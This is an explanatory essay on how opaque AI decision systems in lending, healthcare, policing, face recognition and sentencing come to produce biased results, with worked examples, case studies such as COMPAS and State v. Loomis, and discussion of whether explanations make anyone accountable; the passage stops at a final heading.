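# How opaque AI systems produce biased or harmful decisions, and whether explanations make anyone answerable for them

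## What a black box is, and what it means to be accountable

Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a loan, a job, a course of treatment or parole. Many of these systems are black boxes. People can see what goes in and what comes out but not how the system gets from one to the other, because the owner keeps it secret, because it is too complex, or both. Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to make such systems understandable. Much of the interest in it comes from concern about accountability. If nobody can see how a system reached a biased or harmful decision, people may not notice the problem, and nobody may answer for it. Many researchers and policymakers hope that explanations can prevent this. How much explanations can help depends largely on what counts as an explanation and what it takes to hold someone accountable.

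### From past cases to a decision

Most of the systems in dispute get their rules from data instead of having a programmer write them by hand. The Royal Society's *Explainable AI* (2019), a policy briefing by Britain's national academy of sciences, describes one of the main methods, supervised learning. Developers give the system many past cases, each with a label that gives the known answer, and the system finds a pattern that links the cases to the labels. For a lender, each case is a past loan. Its features are the recorded facts about the borrower, such as income or address, and its label is whether the borrower repaid.

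Training mostly consists of setting weights, the numbers that determine how much each feature affects the output. Typically, the training program starts with provisional weights, computes a prediction for every old loan, measures how far the predictions are from the labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It repeats this until further adjustments make little improvement. The developers can then use the finished weights to make predictions about people who were not in the records.

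An AI system usually produces a score, which becomes a decision only when someone sets a cut-off or a member of staff considers the score and decides. In government, the system usually informs an official, who makes the decision, according to *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (Busuioc, 2020), which examines public bodies' use of algorithms.

An invented lender can stand in for the real ones. Its model has three features, each either 0 or 1:

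Score = 40 + 30I + 20T − 25Z

I is 1 if the applicant has a stable income, T is 1 if they have been in the same job for a long time, and Z is 1 if they live in a postcode with many past defaults. The lender approves anyone with at least 60 points. Three yes-or-no features give only eight kinds of applicant, so the whole model fits in a small table.

| Applicant has | Other postcodes (Z = 0) | Postcode with many past defaults (Z = 1) |
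|---|---|---|
| Neither stable income nor long tenure | 40, refuse | 15, refuse |
| Long tenure only | 60, approve | 35, refuse |
| Stable income only | 70, approve | 45, refuse |
| Both | 90, approve | 65, approve |

Ana has a stable income, started her job recently and lives in one of the marked postcodes. Her score is 40 + 30 + 0 − 25 = 45. The lender refuses her and does not show her the formula.

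The weight of −25 on Ana's postcode could have come straight from the old loan records, without anyone at the lender deciding that people who live there should meet a higher standard. Ana's neighbours still need both a stable income and a long tenure, while applicants from elsewhere need only one of the two. Because people of different ethnicities often live in different places, the weight can also make the lender's approval rates differ between ethnic groups.

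### Secrecy, lack of expertise, complexity

Ana cannot see any of this. The sociologist Jenna Burrell's 2016 article, *How the machine 'thinks'*, distinguishes three sources of such opacity, summarized here from Besold and Uckelman (2018), *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or state, to protect itself and possibly also to deceive. The second is lack of expertise, since most people cannot read code. The third is complexity. A model may combine so many quantities at once that its arithmetic no longer matches any way people reason, and then even a specialist with full access cannot say in ordinary terms why a case came out as it did.

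Ana's problem is that the lender keeps its formula secret. Anyone who can add could check it if they had it. She may not even know which facts the formula uses, and it might never occur to her that her postcode is one of them. Burrell also notes that people affected by such systems may not know what information went into them.

COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, is a real case of the same sort. It is a fairly simple statistical model, and Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that its opacity comes from trade-secret protection, which forced disclosure could remedy. Besold and Uckelman think that explanation tools can help with lack of expertise and with complexity, but that secrecy is hard to remove and sometimes should be kept. The two views are compatible, because a court or legislature can make a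 company publish its model even though software cannot.

Disclosure does not remove opacity that comes from complexity. The standard example is the deep neural network, in which many layers of simple units pass numbers to one another. Busuioc writes that such a network can have hundreds of layers, thousands of features and millions of weights. In a network that sorts pictures, early layers may respond to edges and later ones to faces, but when engineers reconstruct what the layers in between are doing, they often find patterns that mean nothing to people. If the owner published every weight, the network would no longer be secret, but it would be about as hard to understand as before.

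*Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* warned in 2017 against overestimating the problem of opacity, since many decision systems use decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions) and other models that people can read. *What explainable AI is, why it matters*, a guest post on the OECD's AI policy site, treats large language models (the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) as the hardest case, because of their size and because a small change in the wording of a question can greatly change the answer.

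### Models people can read, and explanations after the fact

An organisation can avoid complexity by choosing an interpretable model, one simple enough for people to see how it reaches its output. Or it can keep a complex model and add a post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method accounts for the output afterwards.

Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) distinguish three degrees of interpretability in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 publications. At the most demanding level, a person could work through the entire model unaided. At the next, a person can make sense of every input, weight and calculation, though perhaps not of the whole at once. At the least demanding, specialists can analyse mathematically how the procedure will behave. The invented lender's formula meets the most demanding standard, but a list of several thousand simple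 rules does not, because nobody can hold them all in mind.

Some post-hoc methods only feed inputs to the model and record its outputs, without access to its internals. Others build a second, simpler model, such as a decision tree, to imitate the complex one. The simpler model can rely on different variables from the original, so Busuioc considers it an approximation and a weakness. Faithfulness is the technical term for how closely an explanation reflects what actually produced the output.

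Besold and Uckelman set a less strict standard, under which an explanation need only be approximately true. It must also address the purpose behind the question and leave the person better able to act. They consider "the algorithm said no" no better as an explanation than a parent's "because I said so". Approximate truth seems reasonable for an applicant who wants a rough idea of where she stands, but much less so for a court that has to establish whether a postcode counted against her.

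Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes the whole model, as the lender's formula does. A local explanation covers one decision. Ana's is that her income added 30 points to her score and her postcode took away 25. An organisation can usually offer only a global explanation before it makes a decision, but it can offer both afterwards. A refused applicant usually wants a local explanation, but it leaves out patterns across decisions, such as how many of Ana's neighbours the lender had turned down.

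### What accountability requires

People often use "accountability" to mean openness, or simply good behaviour. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He was writing about the European Union and wanted a definition narrow enough to let him check whether a given official or agency was accountable.

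Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. It need not be the actor's employer or impose the consequences itself. For example, an ombudsman may expose a failing and leave it to parliament to press the minister. Bovens speaks of consequences rather than sanctions partly because an ombudsman who cannot punish anyone may still get people redress. But he insists that consequences must at least be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information.

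Transparency is therefore not enough to make the lender accountable. If the lender posted its formula on its website, nobody in particular would have the job of questioning it, and the lender might face no consequences, whatever the formula showed.

The definition also rules out the model as the actor, because a model cannot justify its conduct or suffer consequences. Busuioc, who applies Bovens's scheme to algorithms, places responsibility with the people who build, buy and use them. She adds that these people must account for both how the model arrived at its output and what part the output then played in the human decision. An explanation of the model covers only how it arrived at the output.

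Rost's analysis of COMPAS shows that some of Bovens's conditions for accountability can be met without the others. Trade secrecy blocks access to information about how the tool works. There is little questioning, because neither the developer nor the authorities that use the tool have to justify errors before any set forum. Consequences do sometimes follow. Several jurisdictions have restricted or dropped such tools, and in *State v. Loomis* the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges go on using COMPAS only with written warnings about its limits, and not as the factor that determines a sentence. The court had the power to set these limits but could not examine the tool's method. Rost calls accountability here "strained". Disclosing the method would not by itself have created a forum for complaints about errors.

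### The parties

Several parties have a stake in a decision like Ana's, and they want different things from an explanation. Ana, the affected person, wants to know why the lender refused her and whether she can do anything about it. In many places the law gives applicants some right to reasons. The staff who use the system, here a loan officer, need to judge when to rely on the score. The developers, who may work for the lender or an outside supplier, want to find and fix faults. Auditors and regulators check whether the system complies with the law. The public, often through journalists, has an interest in how institutions treat people in general.

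Research has not addressed these interests equally. When Barredo Arrieta and colleagues sorted the literature by purpose, they found dozens of papers on making models more informative or easier to reuse, about 14 on fairness, and one on privacy.

The lender, as the deployer (the organisation that uses the system), knows far more about it than Ana does. Pi (2023), in *Beyond XAI*, argues that opacity widens an existing gap in power between those who decide and those they decide about. It can also be hard to say who on the lender's side should answer for a decision. The loan officer can blame the score, the lender can blame its supplier, and the supplier can blame the data. In the 1990s the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this as the problem of "many hands". *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* recounts her warning that responsibility for computer systems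 spreads over so many people that none of them seems to carry it, and that everyone then finds it convenient to blame the computer.

### The argument in four steps

The case for explanation as a route to accountability runs like this:

1. Models make systematic errors, which fall again and again on the same sorts of people.
2. Opacity hides those errors.
3. Explanations reveal them.
4. People who see the errors can get them corrected.

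Barredo Arrieta and colleagues write that interpretability helps "to detect, and consequently, correct from bias in the training dataset". Mitja Kara, writing for the AI ethics institute of the Technical University of Munich, argues that explanations let people contest decisions, hold developers responsible and improve the systems, and that without them biased patterns in the data can go undetected and unchallenged, leaving victims no meaningful way to appeal.

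Few people dispute that AI models go wrong. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a review of earlier surveys, lists several causes, including scarce or biased training data and overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training data that will not recur in new cases. But the fact that models go wrong does not show that explanations are the way to detect their errors.

On the second step, the Royal Society holds that checking a system for bias takes at least some transparency. COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, complicates this claim. Journalists at ProPublica compared defendants' scores with who went on to reoffend, and reported that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The developer disputed the standard of fairness behind that finding, but the journalists had still found the disparity without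 access to the code.

The third step applies naturally to lending. *Towards AI Transparency and Accountability* (2023) suggests that a regulator could compare how strongly postcodes affect loan decisions at different banks. A bank that relies on postcodes much more than its rivals may be redlining, which means denying credit to whole neighbourhoods without good reason. Ana's lender might well stand out. The comparison would work only if the regulator could get faithful explanations from every bank.

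The fourth step is the least technical and perhaps the most doubtful. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that the standard kinds of explanation give a person too little ground for overturning the decision made about them. Ana could learn that her postcode took 25 points off her score and still be unable to show that the refusal was a mistake. She would also need somebody with the power to reverse it. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) says that, as well as explanations, staff must have the authority to reject the system's recommendations, and their employers must not penalise them for disagreeing with it.

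## How trained models come to make biased or harmful decisions

The first of the four steps in the argument for explanation has the most evidence behind it. Researchers have documented systematic errors in models for health care, policing, criminal justice and face analysis, and in several cases they have worked out the cause. The remedy depends on the cause. Collecting more data will not fix a model trained to predict the wrong thing, and some disparities would remain even if the predictions were as good as possible.

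### The wrong target

When developers cannot measure the thing they want a model to predict, they train it on a label that stands in for it.

Many US health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who would benefit most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these tools. Outsiders can usually see only such a tool's outputs, but these researchers also had its inputs, the quantity its makers had trained it to predict, and the patients' later medical records.

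The researchers studied 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward anyone whose risk score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. When the researchers compared Black and white patients with the same score, they found that the Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia.

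The problem was the tool's label, each patient's total medical costs in the following year. Race was not an input. The tool predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' care cost on average $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. Because hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients who were just as ill, an accurate forecast of costs necessarily understated their needs.

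The study's best-known figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation measures the size of the gap but does not show what a better model would achieve, because it relies on knowing how ill the patients turned out to be.

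The researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the outcome they were trained to predict. The model that predicted costs selected a top group that was 14.1% Black, compared with 26.7% for the model that predicted active chronic conditions. The conditions model was also better at finding illness, since its top group accounted for 14.8% of all active chronic conditions among the test patients, compared with 10.5% for the cost model.

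Having doctors in the process made little difference. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if people with similar scores had been picked at random.

Cost was a defensible label because insurers record it reliably and the programmes exist partly to save money. When the researchers told the manufacturer their findings, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and got the same result. Together they replaced the label with one that combined health and cost, keeping the inputs and training method the same. This reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

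### Data that leave people out

If few of the past cases used for training come from one group, mistakes about its members add little to the total error that training reduces. The model can then be accurate on average but inaccurate for that group.

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial products that classify people in photographs as male or female. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one standard set of test photographs and 86.2% of another, so the researchers built their own set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. A dermatologist labelled the skin types. The products' overall accuracy was between 87.9% and 93.7%, but their errors were mostly on darker-skinned women.

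By August 2018 all three companies had released new versions, and a retest on the same portraits found much smaller gaps at two of them.

| Product | Error rate, darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate, lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Gap in 2017 (percentage points) | Gap in August 2018 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 0.0% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.8% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
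| IBM | 34.7% | 0.3% | 34.4 | 16.7 |

The retest also covered Amazon and Kairos, two companies the first study had not named. Their error rates for darker-skinned women were 31.4% and 22.5%.

None of the three original companies disclosed its training data, so it is an inference that unrepresentative data caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru ruled out the possibility that portrait quality alone explained the gap. The European portraits tended to be better than the African ones, but the pattern was much the same among South African members alone, whose portraits were sharp and consistent. The rapid improvement after publication also suggests that the errors were avoidable.

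British police forces use face-search software to compare pictures of suspects with a database of more than 19 million custody photographs. Late in 2025 the Home Office, the interior ministry, admitted that the software was biased, after tests by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the software, at a lower setting, produced a match for someone who was not in the database in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate for Black women was 9.9%.

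People choose how similar two faces must be for facial recognition software to report a match, and a lower threshold gives the police more leads but also more false ones. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that the software's bias had been known for over a year. The article also says that police forces successfully argued against a measure to address the bias, complaining that it gave them fewer potential suspects. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, says in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had heard nothing about the bias despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

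A different product did much better. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* says that the software intended for a new national service produced no false matches for any group at any setting tested. Error rates alone cannot show whether training data explains the difference. A UK parliamentary committee has since asked the Home Office how many people the police have arrested after a mistaken match, citing a February 2026 report of an Asian man arrested over a burglary 100 miles away.

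### Conditions the model was not built for

A model can also fail because a hospital or bank uses it in a place or period unlike the one its training data came from. One well-studied case involves sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Epic, a US company that sells hospital record-keeping software, also sells a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis throughout their stay.

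*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Patients developed sepsis in about 7% of these stays. At the alert level the study examined, the model raised an alarm in 18% of all stays, but only about one in eight of those alarms was correct, and the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases.

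Wong and colleagues also calculated how often Epic's tool gave a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. They found 63%, compared with the 76% to 83% that Epic had reported and the 50% expected from guessing. A hospital that relied on Epic's figures would have considerably overestimated how well the tool distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it.

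An alarm is of little use if it comes after the doctor has acted. In the Michigan study, the model picked out only 183 patients with sepsis, 7% of those with the condition, who had not received antibiotics promptly. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) found that the model did about as well as guessing when the analysis included only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. The model may have been picking up the tests and treatments that doctors order once they are worried. Such a model can look accurate in old records, where the order of events is easy to overlook, but be of almost no help on a ward.

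Conditions can also change after a hospital installs a model. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) reports that the Michigan hospital switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020. Covid-19 had brought in many feverish patients who did not have bacterial sepsis, so fever no longer had the same relationship to bacterial sepsis as in the training data. In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and was advising hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it.

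### Predictions that shape the next round of data

In the sepsis case, outside changes affected the data, but sometimes the model's own output changes it. Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to recommend where to send patrols. Officers then record the crimes they come across there, and those records go back into the software.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled predictive policing as draws from an urn. Suppose a city has a northern and a southern district, and the urn holds balls marked "north" and "south". Each day the police draw a ball, send their one officer to that district and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball with the same mark. The balls represent the crime records, and the draw represents the software's recommendation.

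Say an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime on a visit to the north and an 11% chance in the south. If the urn starts half and half, the next ball added will be a southern one with probability 11/21, or about 52%, which is what the crime rates warrant. But suppose the south's share of the balls has reached 70%. The probability is now

(0.7 × 11) / (0.7 × 11 + 0.3 × 10) = 72%.

The crime rates have not changed, but the south gains more records because the officer goes there more often. The probability that the next record comes from the south is always a little higher than the south's current share, so the share tends to keep growing, and Ensign and colleagues prove that it approaches 100%. The police eventually send nearly every patrol to a district with barely more crime than its neighbour. If the two crime rates are equal, the police cannot learn this from the records, and the long-run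 split depends on the starting records and on luck.

Crimes reported by residents weaken the effect, because people can report a crime whether or not an officer is nearby, but they do not eliminate it. Using data from Oakland, California, the researchers simulated patrols in the two areas with the most recorded drug crime. Estimates of actual drug use implied that the first area should get 56.7% of the patrols. When the urn contained only police-discovered crimes, that area got all the patrols. The researchers also simulated PredPol, a commercial product, and its recommendations varied widely from one run to the next without settling on the correct split.

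These simulations do not show what happened on Oakland's streets, and they favor the software in one respect by assuming that officers find crime in proportion to how much there is. Under that assumption, police who spend 90% of their time in one of two districts can correct the data simply by discarding 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. In the simulations, this brought patrols close to the correct split. The correction requires no access to the software's internals because it changes only the data going in. But it might not work if officers look harder for crime in some places than in others.

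Lenders have a related problem, because they find out whether someone repays only if they lend to that person. Ana's lender refuses everyone in the marked postcodes who, like her, has a stable income but has not been in the job for long, so it collects no new evidence about whether they repay. If the 25-point deduction is too harsh on them, the lender will not learn this from its future records unless it lends to some of them anyway.

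### Features that stand in for a group

Leaving information about ethnicity out of the lender's formula does not prevent ethnic bias, and a small calculation shows why.

Suppose applicants belong to one of two groups, A and B. In both groups, 60% have a stable income and 50% have been in their job for a long time. Having a stable income and having been in a job for a long time are independent of each other and of where people live. The only difference is that 10% of group A live in the marked postcodes, compared with 60% of group B.

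Outside the marked postcodes, the lender refuses only applicants with neither, who make up 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, so it approves 80%. Inside them it approves only applicants with both, who make up 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%. The approval rates are therefore:

- **Group A:** 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75%
- **Group B:** 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%

Without the postcode deduction, the lender would approve 80% of each group. With it, the lender refuses loans to a further 5% of group A and 30% of group B. If equal numbers apply from each group, six out of every seven applicants from the marked postcodes belong to group B, so the lender can infer a good deal about an applicant's group from the postcode without ever asking for it.

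In the doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) calls simply deleting the protected characteristic naive, because other features still encode it. Ferrara also points out that equal approval rates do not prove that a model treats groups alike. One feature may favour a group and another count against it, so the two effects cancel out in the totals while individuals still face different standards.

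It would also be a mistake to treat every difference in approval rates as bias, since a difference may come from a feature that is relevant to the decision. If people in the marked postcodes default more often than others with the same income and tenure, the lender can argue that its deduction reflects risk. Otherwise, it is refusing good customers. The approval rates of 75% and 50% cannot settle this because they don't show who would have repaid.

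Small groups make the comparison harder still. Suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants in every group. In a random sample of 20 people from one group, the approval rate could easily fall anywhere between 40% and 80%. In a sample of 2,000, it would probably be within about two percentage points of 60%. An auditor who divides applicants by race, sex and age together soon ends up with groups of 20. Ferrara argues that auditors should test whether a gap is larger than chance would produce, instead of comparing every gap with one fixed threshold.

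### Standards of fairness that conflict

Even with plenty of data, people can disagree about which rates should be equal across groups. This was the main disagreement over the COMPAS reoffending scores.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its journalists obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. They checked whether each defendant had a new arrest within two years, and counted any score above "low" as a prediction of reoffending. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, defended the tool with a different measure. Both sides could point to the same data:

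| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, but scored as higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffended, but scored as low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Scored as higher risk, and did reoffend | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the first two rows, and Northpointe emphasised the third, where the figures are close, so a judge can read a higher-risk score in much the same way whatever the defendant's race.

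It would be natural to ask for a tool that satisfies both sides. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this is generally impossible when the groups reoffend at different rates. Four quantities are involved:

- **p**, the base rate, is the share of a group who reoffend.
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the share of those scored as higher risk who do reoffend.
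- **FNR**, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool scores as low risk.
- **FPR**, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool scores as higher risk.

For any group and any yes-or-no prediction, they are linked by the identity

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR).

With a base rate of 0.5, 500 of 1,000 defendants reoffend. A tool with a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.3 flags 70% of them, or 350 people. If its positive predictive value (PPV) is 0.6, those 350 are 60% of everyone it flags, so it flags about 583 people in total. About 233 of these do not reoffend, which is 47% of the 500 non-reoffenders. This percentage is the false positive rate.

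A second group of 1,000 defendants has a base rate of 0.3 and the same PPV and FNR. The tool flags 210 of the 300 reoffenders. At the same PPV, it must flag 350 people in all, including 140 of the 700 who do not reoffend, which is a false positive rate of 20%. Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, but people who do not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group.

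When groups have different base rates, the developer of an imperfect tool could equalize the false positive rates only by letting the positive predictive value or the false negative rate differ. In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Some critics thought ProPublica's cut-off for "higher risk" was too low, but Chouldechova also found a substantial imbalance in the error rates at a higher cut-off.

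A reanalysis, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), found a mistake in how the journalists had built their dataset, which inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate from the correct 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, and that a tool can meet a statistical standard and still do unequal harm, depending on how courts use it. The identity therefore does not show that COMPAS is fair. Suppose a court gave everyone scored as low risk 12 months in prison and everyone else 24. With ProPublica's error rates, among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would serve on average about two and a half months longer than white defendants.

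The base rates are also open to question because arrest may be a poor proxy for crime, as cost was for illness. ProPublica, following Northpointe's definition, counted anyone with a new arrest as a reoffender. If the police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, they will arrest more people there for the same conduct, and the measured base rates will differ more than people's behaviour does.

Deciding which rates to equalise means deciding whose interests come first. A defendant who would not reoffend has most reason to care about the false positive rate, while a judge has reason to want scores that mean the same thing for everyone. The identity shows that a scoring system usually cannot satisfy both, so whoever sets the rules has to choose.

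### Whether any of this requires a complex model

None of these causes requires a complex model. A hospital clerk who ranked patients by last year's bills would have understated Black patients' needs in the same way as the commercial software. A simple model, an urn with two kinds of ball, reproduces the runaway patrols. Commercial face recognition does use complex networks, but a short formula fitted to the same photographs could also do badly on types of faces that rarely appeared in them. A simple risk score can stay in use after the conditions it was built for have changed, and Chouldechova's identity applies equally to a judge's hunches.

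Anyone allowed to read the lender's short formula could find the postcode deduction at once. They would still need to know where each group's members live to work out how much approval rates differ between the groups.

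## What opacity adds, and what changes when a model can be read

If Ana's lender published its formula, it would still refuse her because of the postcode deduction. Opacity adds other harms. Mistakes can last longer because few people are in a position to notice them, and the people they affect may be unable to prove it. Secrecy also makes it easier for the organisation that uses the model and its vendor to blame each other.

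Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, was denied parole after someone made an error on the form used to calculate his COMPAS score, which he noticed only afterwards. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) explains that he could not get the decision changed because he could not show that the error had affected his score. He knew the model's inputs, but to show this he also needed to know how the model weighted them.

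Such errors may be common. COMPAS collects 137 items of information about each person. If staff got 1% of them wrong, about three-quarters of the forms would contain at least one mistake. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) acknowledge in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* that many of those mistakes would not matter, since the score for violent reoffending uses at most 26 of the items. Even so, about 23% of those scores would include a wrong entry.

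A readable formula does not prevent typing errors. In California, someone entered a defendant's criminal history wrongly into a simple scoring system, and the man killed a bystander after his release. But anyone who has the formula and the court file can recalculate a simple score.

### A secret score at a sentencing hearing

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) concerned a man whom prosecutors accused of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included a COMPAS chart that rated him high risk on all three scales. The judge cited the score, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years of confinement and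 five of supervision.

Loomis argued that a sentence must rest on accurate information, and that he could not check a score whose weights were a trade secret. The court replied that he could check the inputs. His report listed 21 questions and answers about his past, such as his 12 earlier arrests, and he could correct them or argue that other facts made the score wrong. Much like Rodríguez, he could see the answers but not how much each one counted.

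Because the workings of COMPAS were secret, the two sides could not agree on how it used a defendant's gender. Loomis believed that it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state believed that it only compared men with other men. The court never found out who was right, but it approved the use of gender, reasoning that this makes the predictions more accurate.

All seven justices upheld the sentence, as the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) reports. The trial judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, which made it hard for Loomis to show that the secrecy had harmed him. The court ruled that in future cases judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required the written warnings to mention the secrecy and the fact that nobody had yet tested COMPAS on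 Wisconsin's population.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and received few answers. They had also turned down a brief from Northpointe, the developer, although Abrahamson wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get."

A warning does not show a judge how to correct for the problem. Suppose a defendant has just joined a drug treatment programme that COMPAS does not take into account. A judge who doesn't know how much age or past arrests added to the score can't work out how much to adjust it for the programme. Rudin and colleagues think the judge must then either ignore the score or let it largely determine the decision.

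### Teachers who could not check their scores

A year later, the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas was more sympathetic to a similar complaint in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). The case concerned software that rated teachers by how much their pupils' test results improved compared with the state average. The software company, SAS, divided each teacher's result by a measure of its statistical uncertainty, and a teacher who scored below −2 fell into the lowest of five categories.

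In 2012 the district made low scores a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract, and set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. It said that it never dismissed anyone on the scores alone, but the judge found evidence in its own records that it had.

SAS kept its method secret from both the district and the teachers. The district admitted that it did not check the scores or pay anyone else to do so. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, even with far more access to the code than a teacher would get. If someone found a mistake, the district would not promptly correct it. It told teachers that changing one score meant paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's score too. The judge concluded that a teacher could not be sure of her own score without the data behind all the others.

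In an earlier case, two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs over drug tests after the laboratory's samples were destroyed. An appeals court held that they were entitled to test the evidence themselves, and the Texas judge thought the teachers were too. He did not order SAS to reveal its secrets. He thought the remedy for a policy that relied on uncheckable scores was to overturn the policy.

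The teachers also argued that the scores were too unreliable to be a useful measure of teaching. They lost on that point because the constitution allows governments to use imprecise methods. Only their complaint that they could not check the scores went forward. When the case settled, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that they could not independently test or challenge, according to AFT, the national teachers' union. American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017) reports that the district also paid $237,000 towards the local union's legal fees. The settlement dealt with opacity and left open whether pupils' test results are a good measure of teaching, so a district could comply while using a poor measure, as long as teachers could check the calculations.

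### Guessing at COMPAS from outside

Secrecy can also mislead the people who investigate a model. In the formula given in the published guide to COMPAS, every extra year of age lowers the score by the same amount. Rudin and colleagues tested this on data from Broward County, Florida. They picked out people with no criminal history who were facing their first arrest, who should therefore have had the lowest possible score for their age. If the guide was right, a graph of those scores against age would be a straight line.

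The relationship between age and the raw score turned out to be nonlinear. On the general reoffending scale, each extra year of age lowered the score by about 0.056 up to the age of 33, but by only 0.021 after 50. Northpointe replied that the guide's description was informal, but Rudin and colleagues pointed out that the description was an equation.

The way scores change with age affects the argument about race. Besides comparing error rates, ProPublica reported that Black defendants received higher scores even after allowing for age, sex and criminal history. That analysis assumed a straight-line relationship between age and score. Black defendants in the data were younger (their median age was 27, against 33 for white defendants), so a wrong assumption about age could make race seem to affect scores when it did not. When Rudin and colleagues subtracted their estimate of the age effect,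 knowing a defendant's race barely helped to predict the rest of the score. In their best model, the typical error was 0.506 with race and 0.520 without.

This weakens one of ProPublica's findings, but it does not clear COMPAS. The researchers did not have the answers to the questions about work, education and drug use, and only Northpointe could confirm their reconstruction. They had also guessed wrong, counting past charges when COMPAS counts arrests. After Northpointe corrected them, they found a somewhat clearer link between the scores and criminal history.

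The gap in error rates also remains, though a model can produce such a gap without using race. A rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under has a false positive rate about ten percentage points higher for Black than for white defendants. With a rule that simple, people can at least see where the gap comes from and argue about whether age is a fair basis for the decision.

### Whether secrecy buys accuracy

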